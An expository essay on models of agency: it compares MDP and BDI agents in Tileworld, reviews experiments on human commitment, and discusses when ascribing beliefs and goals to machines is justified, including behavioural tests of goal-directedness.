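A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a problem by its possible states, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The solution is a policy, which specifies an action for every state. An agent with an optimal policy never has to replan. It looks up its current state and takes the action the policy specifies, so it does not need to store an intention.

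The difficulty is to compute the policy. On a grid of n × n squares, the agent can be on any of n² squares, and each square either has a hole or doesn't, so the number of states is

n² × 2^(n²).

This gives 4,608 states for a 3 × 3 grid, 1,048,576 for 4 × 4 and 838,860,800 for 5 × 5. A 7 × 7 grid has more than 10¹⁶ states, and by the same formula a 20 × 20 grid has about 10¹²³. Simari and Parsons put the limit for an exact solution at 4 × 4, or perhaps 5 × 5. A BDI agent plans one route at a time, and planning each route takes time proportional to the size of the grid.

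For larger grids, Simari and Parsons had to approximate the optimal policy. Some of their MDP agents considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. Another covered a 7 × 7 area by combining the solutions for four overlapping 4 × 4 grids. They compared these agents with a BDI agent that Schut had developed, running each agent 20 times at each rate of change. They measured the number of holes each agent reached as a proportion of all the holes that appeared.

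On the 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation took account of the three nearest holes. It outperformed the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could replan instantly. On the 20 × 20 grid, a BDI agent that spent two time steps on each replanning did far better than the MDP agents when the world changed slowly. It never did worse than they did, although the gap narrowed when the world changed very fast and many holes disappeared before any agent could reach them. In a later book, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, Simari and Parsons also conclude that the MDP approach is better in small worlds but loses this advantage in worlds too large to solve exactly.

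The result on the small grid fits the view that intentions substitute for calculation that is too demanding for the agent. The result on the large grid is harder to interpret because the BDI agent could see the whole grid, while one MDP agent could see only three squares in each direction, or 49 of the 400 squares, and the other took account of only three holes. The BDI agent's advantage may have come from seeing more holes rather than from keeping to its plans. Simari and Parsons could reply that a BDI agent can look at the whole grid because planning a single route takes little computation. That is a good reason to use the BDI design, but unlike a comparison of bold and cautious agents, it doesn't separate the effect of commitment from that of better information.

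### Can a translation leave out desires?

*On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) also shows how to translate between the two designs. An agent that follows a policy traces a route through the possible states. The translation follows this route to a state better than its neighbours and treats reaching that state as the intention. In the other direction, a collection of planned routes becomes a policy if the agent does nothing in states that no route covers, though Simari and Parsons admit that this is not a very good policy.

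To compare plans, they suggest dividing the reward at each step by the step's number and adding up the results. A hole worth 1 point that is three steps away has a value of 1/3, and one worth 2 points that is eight steps away has a value of 2/8, so the agent should go to the nearer one. They prove that a BDI agent's plan follows the optimal policy if the agent always picks the best intention and the best plan for it, and breaks ties in the same way as the policy. This condition is hard to meet because a BDI agent usually chooses what to achieve before it works out how, so it would have to pick the best intention without knowing how many steps it would take.

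Simari and Parsons say that rewards and desires can effectively be ignored in the translation, because rewards serve only to determine a policy, and desires are only a step towards intentions. This applies only once the policy or the intentions exist, and the agent's designer or the agent itself still needs rewards or desires to arrive at them. If every reward in an MDP were zero, all policies would be equally good and there would be no basis for selecting one. The MDP agents in Tileworld, like the BDI agents, get their task from the experimenters, in the form of a reward for reaching holes.

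### People who keep to a destination

Cheng and colleagues used MDPs to test whether people form intentions even when this makes them perform worse. They had participants play games in which they moved a figure across a map to one of two equally desirable restaurants. They told participants to use as few steps as possible and did not mention commitment. They then compared the participants with an MDP agent that had the same two destinations. Both the people and the agent therefore had goals from the start, and the experiments tested whether people also commit to one of them.

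In four experiments, Cheng and colleagues found three patterns in people's behaviour that the MDP agent did not show:

- *Goal perseverance.* Suppose a player is heading for restaurant A when an unexpected drift leaves her closer to B. The MDP agent goes to B, but people tended to continue to A.
- *Self-binding.* People avoided paths that kept both restaurants within reach and preferred ones that led to only one of them.
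- *Temporal leap.* People committed themselves to a later destination before they had reached the current one.

Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, tested the third pattern with 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds in Hangzhou. The children moved a blue dot around a 15 × 15 grid to "eat" red dots as quickly as possible. Two red dots were always on the screen. When a child ate one, a new dot appeared, and the child could go to either the new dot or the remaining old one. The new dot could be anywhere from five squares nearer than the old one to five squares further away. A child who had already settled on the old dot as her next target should favour it, even when the new one was closer.

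Zhai and colleagues measured how often each group chose the old dot, and compared the children with adults from one of the earlier experiments. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Group | All distances | Equal distances only |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 56.5% (51–62) | 59.8% (52–67) |
| Six-year-olds | 56.6% (51–62) | 58.4% (52–65) |
| Five-year-olds | 44.2% (37–51) | 41.6% (33–50) |

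The figures for equal distances cannot establish commitment by themselves, because a maximising agent loses nothing by choosing the old dot when the two are equally far away. The unequal distances are more informative. If all seven differences in distance came up equally often, the two figures for adults imply that they chose the old dot in about 56 per cent of the unequal cases, compared with exactly 50 per cent for an agent that always went to the nearer dot. The adults' bias towards the old dot is small, but it isn't limited to ties.

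The six-year-olds showed the same result as the adults, which replicates it with new participants, though the study comes from the same research group. The five-year-olds leaned towards the new dots, but this evidence is weaker because both of their confidence intervals reach 50 per cent. Zhai and colleagues also gave the children an attention test in which one cartoon animal served as a cue for the next. Children who used the cue more to prepare tended to choose the old dot more often, with a correlation of 0.40.

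Cheng and colleagues conclude that intention is a distinct mental state beyond desire. The experiments count against a model in which people maximise reward and planning takes no effort, but less clearly against one in which planning a new route takes effort. Zhai and colleagues point out that the new dot appears before the child has moved towards the old one, so changing her mind wastes no steps. But it could still take more thought, and a person who wanted to save effort might keep to the old target for that reason. Cheng and colleagues themselves suggest that saving computation may be one of the functions of intention.

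The other function they suggest is to make people predictable. In a further study, *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues propose that even someone acting alone commits herself as if an audience were watching. Across three experiments, they found stronger commitment when people acted in front of others. Participants committed earlier when an observer only watched, and later when a second player was playing their own game. Participants with a second player also coordinated their choices to avoid conflicts, although the game did not require it.

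## Does calling something a BDI agent describe its behaviour or its inner workings?

Cheng and colleagues inferred people's commitment only from how they steered a figure across a screen. An observer could likewise say that a program wants something because this fits what it does, even if nothing inside the program corresponds to a goal. Other writers hold that a goal is a representation inside the agent that steers its behaviour, in which case someone who has only watched a system can be wrong about whether it has one. The BDI logicians accept attributing goals on the basis of behaviour, although the systems they build contain parts labelled as beliefs and intentions.

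### When is it right to say that a machine wants something?

In a passage that Shoham quotes, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He calls it useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair it. An ascription can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. McCarthy thought ascription was most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we hardly know. He added that it is perhaps never logically required, even for humans.

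The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of describing things the intentional stance. On Shoham's reading of him, the issue is whether we can coherently view a system as having intentions, not whether it really has them. Dennett's main argument is that the stance saves a lot of work. *Temporal Analysis of the Dynamics of Beliefs, Desires, and Intentions* (Jonker, Treur and de Vries, 2002) quotes his example of throwing a brick at someone. You can easily predict that he will duck, because he sees the brick coming and doesn't want it to hit him. Nobody could make the same prediction by tracing the particles from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles.

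Shoham builds the idea into his definition of an agent as anything whose state someone views as made up of mental components such as beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. He therefore writes that agenthood is "in the mind of the programmer". A device could stop being an agent without changing, if its programmer came to think of it only as a mechanism. Shoham remarks that people tend to give up mental explanations as they learn how things work. For example, children of four to six may claim that clouds move because they follow us around, but older children no longer do.

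### The light switch

Shoham uses a light switch as an example of ascribing mental states pointlessly. We can describe the switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so exactly when it believes we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it. This description is coherent and its predictions are never wrong, but it gains us nothing because we already have a simpler account of how a switch works.

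He does not conclude that people may apply mental words however they like. If the labels were arbitrary, a programmer could swap "belief" and "commitment", or call the two components F112 and F358. He sets three conditions for applying a mental term to part of a machine:

- There is a precise theory of the attitude, which roughly matches the ordinary use of the word.
- Someone has shown that the part of the machine obeys the theory.
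- The theory does real work in analysing or designing the machine.

Suppose the switch's belief is the position of its lever, with "up" meaning that people want current. The theory can be a simple logic of belief that forbids contradictions. The lever can't be up and down at once, so the switch meets the first two conditions. It fails the third, since an electrician learns nothing from the logic that she can't see from the wiring.

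A goal in AgentSpeak(L) has trouble meeting the second condition instead. When Rao's waste-clearing robot adopts the goal of being in lane d, it does not also adopt the goal of being in lane c or d. The usual BDI logics would give it both goals, because the second follows from the first. Shoham allows some mismatch between a theory and common sense, as long as it won't mislead anyone in the case at hand. For example, a logic in which agents know every consequence of what they know is harmless for simple facts but useless for reasoning about codes that depend on hard problems in number theory. But here the mismatch is between the theory and the machine, so the robot's designer would do better to choose a weaker theory, such as one that just lists the agent's goals.

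### What the BDI authors claim

In AgentSpeak(L), published in 1996, Rao started from the program and had its designers ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions to it from outside. He hoped this would bring the theory of BDI agents closer to the practice.

A year earlier, Rao and Georgeff had stated that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not have an identifiable data structure for each. A controller made only of equations could therefore satisfy a BDI specification. They give practical reasons for including the three structures in their own design. Labelled beliefs and intentions are useful when the system has to communicate with people or other programs, and should make the system easier to build, maintain and check. These reasons don't imply that a system must have the structures to be a BDI agent.

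In *Formal Methods in DAI*, a chapter on logic in distributed artificial intelligence, Singh, Rao and Georgeff distinguish two uses of a logic. The agent may reason in it, or the designer may use it to reason about the agent. In the second case, the agent may not be able to reason at all. They say that terms such as "belief" and "intention" let a designer state what an agent might do without regard to how it is built.

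Their definition of intention follows the same approach. A model assigns the agent a set of paths into the future that it "is interpreted as having selected or preferred", and the agent intends whatever comes about on all of them. The definition does not specify who does the interpreting or on what evidence, and nothing in the set itself marks it as a set of intentions. According to the chapter, goals and intentions have much the same semantic structure but differ in how they relate to other attitudes and how they change over time.

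A system can still fail to meet a BDI specification, so the specification isn't empty. If it says that a landing controller intends to hold an aircraft at the next moment, and the controller doesn't try to, the controller violates the axiom that agents attempt the basic actions they intend to do next. But a system that passes every such check may or may not have a goal inside it.

### Serving an end and following a goal

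Barnard and Simon (2003), in *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, hold that an agent can genuinely pursue a goal only if it can represent that goal. On this view, a forest fire only acts as if it wanted to consume everything around it, because it has no conception of that aim, even though people say that it wants to. Barnard and Simon say that an organism likewise acts for the sake of its biological ends only in the way that a river flows for the sake of reaching the sea.

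Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, describes how an end can shape behaviour without being represented. Some effects of a behaviour cause it to recur, for instance because animals that behave in this way leave more offspring. He calls such an effect a function. Sneezing serves to clear the nose, but a person can sneeze without having any idea of a clear nose. An agent with a goal, by contrast, compares a represented state with the world, finds a mismatch and then looks for an action that will remove it. A woman who can't breathe through her nose and looks for a handkerchief, first in a drawer and then in her coat, is following a goal.

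Castelfranchi thinks psychologists often mistake functions for unconscious intentions. He also describes a case between the two, the anticipatory classifier, which makes this mistake easier. An anticipatory classifier is a rule that links a condition to an action and an expected result. For example, a driver who brakes by habit at a red light expects the car to slow down, and will be surprised if it doesn't. Her expectation represents a result, and when it comes true it strengthens the habit. But it doesn't start the action, since she responds to the red light without first comparing the car's speed with a speed she wants.

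| | Does the agent represent the result? | What starts the action? | What does success do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | no | a trigger | helps the behaviour to recur |
| Anticipatory classifier | yes, as something to expect | a trigger | strengthens the rule |
| Goal | yes, as something to bring about | a mismatch between the result and the world | ends the pursuit |

The same movement can shift from one row to another. A learner driver decides to stop at a red light, but later she stops automatically. If an ambulance comes up behind her with its siren on, the habit is no longer enough and she has to decide again. On an ordinary day, someone watching from the pavement couldn't tell whether she was deciding or responding.

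Barnard and Simon admit that this is a general difficulty. If we count only what is labelled purposive in our model, we will probably leave out things that pursue goals, and if we count everything that looks purposive, we will include too much. They still want to say that a football player is an agent in a way that a glacier is not, even though both can uproot a young tree. But they find the two kinds of action effectively indistinguishable without some access to the motive behind an action.

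The objection to the ascription view is right that the fire and the woman with the blocked nose differ, but it does not refute McCarthy, who asked only what an ascription conveys about a machine and whether it helps. If someone who says that a machine has a goal means that it contains a representation of a result and is steered by it, then by McCarthy's own standard the ascription is legitimate only if the machine contains such a representation.

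### Where do the goal worlds come from?

The logic of knowledge can be defined in terms of a machine's states. Shoham describes how researchers on distributed systems, in which several processors exchange messages, used the phrase "processor A doesn't know yet that the network is back up". To make this exact, they defined a possible world as a possible combination of the states of all the processors. The worlds accessible to a processor are those in which its own state is the same as it is now.

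Suppose A keeps a record of whether the network is up, and changes it from "down" to "up" only when B sends word. Three states of the system are possible:

| State | Network | A's record |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | up | down |
| s2 | down | down |
| s3 | up | up |

In s1, A's record is "down", as it is in s2. Both states are accessible to A, so A doesn't know that the network is up. In s3, A does know, because no other state has the same record. B can also know that A doesn't know, as long as B can tell from its log that it hasn't sent word yet. Anyone with a description of the protocol can work out these facts without deciding what A ought to count as knowing. The researchers could in principle have dropped the word "know" and talked only about states, but the statements would have been too complicated to follow.

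The BDI logics have no such rule for goals. Using the rule for knowledge again would only produce knowledge, because A's state determines which situations A cannot rule out, but not which of them it favours. The weather station had the sunrise as a goal because its modeller used the same set of worlds for beliefs and goals. Michael Wooldridge named the problem in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (2000). In his sense, a theory is grounded if its models correspond to the possible runs of a program.

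A rule is easy to give if we already know which part of a machine holds its goal. In Rao and Georgeff's air traffic program, each aircraft agent has a desired arrival time, and its goal worlds are those in which it arrives at that time. They also come close to giving a rule for intentions, saying that the stack of plans a program is working through efficiently captures all the paths in the agent's intention-accessible worlds. The program generates these paths from its plan library only as it needs them. In both cases, though, the designer has first decided that the arrival time is a desire and that the stack is an intention.

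Castelfranchi's account of goals suggests a way to check such a decision. Take a thermostat that holds two numbers, 17 and 20. If we warm the room ourselves, the first number rises with the temperature and the second stays the same. If we leave the thermostat alone, it runs the heater until the first number reaches the second. The first number changes to match the room, as a belief should, while the thermostat changes the room to match the second, as it should for a desire. Swapping the labels would be an error, so they are not arbitrary in the way that F112 and F358 would be. However, this method requires us to look inside the machine, and it works best when the machine stores its goal in one place.

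### Reading attitudes off a history

Jonker and colleagues try to ground the attitudes without opening anything. They assume that two copies of an agent that have received the same inputs are in the same state. An observer can then define each attitude by a statement about what the agent has observed in the past, provided that the statement passes certain tests. An agent believes a fact if it has received information that the fact is true and none since that it is false. A statement counts as an intention to do an action, given some opportunity, if two things hold in every observed history:

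- Whenever the statement is true and the agent believes that it has the opportunity, it later does the action.
- Whenever the agent does the action, the statement was true beforehand and the agent believed that it had the opportunity.

A desire has to lead to an intention when there is an additional reason, just as an intention leads to an action when there is an opportunity.

Their example is an animal that is sometimes shown food, and sometimes has a screen in its way. An observer records four histories:

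| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | food, screen | neither | food, screen | food | food; it eats | food; it eats |
| 2 | neither | food | screen | food | food | food; it eats |
| 3 | neither | neither | food, screen | food | food | food |
| 4 | food | neither | food, screen | food, screen | food | food; it eats |

The animal has the opportunity to eat when there is no screen. Jonker and colleagues find that the statement "the animal sees food now and has seen food disappear before" counts as the intention to eat. In the third history, the animal has never seen food disappear, so it doesn't eat even when the food is in front of it.

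This improves on choosing a set of worlds, because a further history could refute the statement. But the four histories also fit a different statement, that the animal sees food now and saw some at time 0 or time 1. That statement does not involve food disappearing, and it would suggest a different account of what the animal has learned. More histories would distinguish between these two statements, but others would still fit.

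Their account of the animal's desire doesn't meet their own definition. They say that the animal desires food when it sees none and has seen some before, and that the additional reason for forming the intention is that there is food. The definition requires every intention to come after a moment when the animal both has the desire and believes the additional reason. No such moment exists, because the animal has the desire only while it sees that there is no food. The example would work if the definition allowed the desire to come first and the belief later.

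The tests also require an agent to have goals, because every action must come from an intention and every intention from a desire. A weather station that prints a forecast must therefore have a desire. Jonker and colleagues say that anyone who wants to allow unintended actions can drop the second half of the test. But a statement that is never true would then pass as an intention, because the first half applies only when the statement is true.

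Jonker and colleagues use their method to predict behaviour, as McCarthy and Dennett would recommend. In their example, a manager notices that an employee tries to get out of tasks that arrive without warning shortly before the deadline. She concludes that the lack of warning produces his desire to avoid them, and starts telling him in advance that an urgent task may come up. She can do this without any view about what is in his head. Jonker and colleagues add that an agent's internal state, if it has any, counts as an intention when it passes the same tests they apply to a statement about the past. An engineer could therefore use those tests to meet Shoham's second condition.

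### Testing a goal description against its rivals

Since 2018, several groups have proposed tests of whether a system's behaviour justifies describing it as pursuing a goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues (2018) build on Dennett's work. They describe a "device" by how it responds to each input and an "agent" by what it is trying to optimise, then use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each kind of description is, given the system's behaviour.

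A simplified version of the calculation shows how this works. Suppose that Rao's robot always takes the shortest way to the bin. An observer moves the bin around and sees five moves:

| Robot's lane | Bin's lane | Move |
|---|---|---|
| b | d | right |
| c | a | left |
| a | c | right |
| d | b | left |
| c | c | stays |

Suppose the device description is a table with an entry for every combination of lanes, and each entry is equally likely to be "left", "right" or "stay". The probability of getting all five moves right is then (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243. Suppose the agent description allows five equally likely goals, where one is to reach the bin and each of the others is to reach a particular lane. Only the goal of reaching the bin fits all five moves, so the probability of the moves is 1 in 5. The odds are therefore 243 to 5 in favour of the agent description. If the observer initially thought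 the two descriptions equally likely, she should now be about 98 per cent confident in the agent description.

For the light switch, by contrast, the evidence favours neither description. A table for it has two entries, one for each position of the lever, so there are four possible tables. There are also four simple goals it could have: to supply current when people want it, to supply it when they don't, always to supply it, and never to supply it. Once the observer has seen both positions, each description gives the behaviour a probability of 1 in 4, and the odds stay even however often she flicks the switch after that. This agrees with Shoham, who thought that describing the switch as an agent was coherent but gained nothing.

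A BDI logic has no counterpart to this calculation. It allows any set of goal worlds that satisfies its axioms, whereas here the observer's evidence can count against a proposed goal, or against the robot having a goal at all. The result depends on which descriptions she compares. If she had included "move towards the bin" among the simple rules for a device, that rule would have predicted the robot's moves as well as the goal did.

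MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with chance instead of with a mechanism. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal, more or less reliably, than by treating every option as equally likely. For a choice between two options the highest score is 1 bit. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never a warm one scores 1 bit for the goal of keeping the room at the right temperature. One that makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time scores

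1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits,

and one that chooses at random scores 0. This is helpful for systems that pursue a goal unreliably, about which the BDI logics have little to say. But the light switch scores the full bit for supplying current when people want it. A high score shows that a goal predicts the behaviour, and not that we need the goal to predict it.

Kenton and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Testing this takes experiments, not just observation. Suppose someone rewires the robot's wheels so that the command to go right takes it left. A robot with a fixed program keeps giving the same commands and never reaches the bin, so by this standard it is not an agent. Its programmer would have written different commands had she known about the wiring,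 so the robot and its programmer together count as an agent. This seems right for a robot whose only purposes are its programmer's.

Everitt and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to large language models in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They test a model's abilities on smaller tasks, then give it a goal and measure how fully it uses those abilities to achieve the goal. Most of the models they tested did not use their abilities fully. Because the experimenters supply the goal, the measure can show how hard a model pursues a task but not whether it has purposes of its own.

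None of these tests can fully replace looking inside. A robot with a stored goal and one with only triggers can behave alike until something goes wrong, so an observer who sees only their ordinary moves must give them the same score. To tell them apart, she can cause an accident, for instance by knocking the waste out of the gripper, and see whether the robot recovers. But a programmer could add a trigger for dropped waste, and the observer would then need another accident. Each recovery is some evidence for a represented goal, because the more accidents the robot recovers from, the less plausible it is that it has a separate rule for each.
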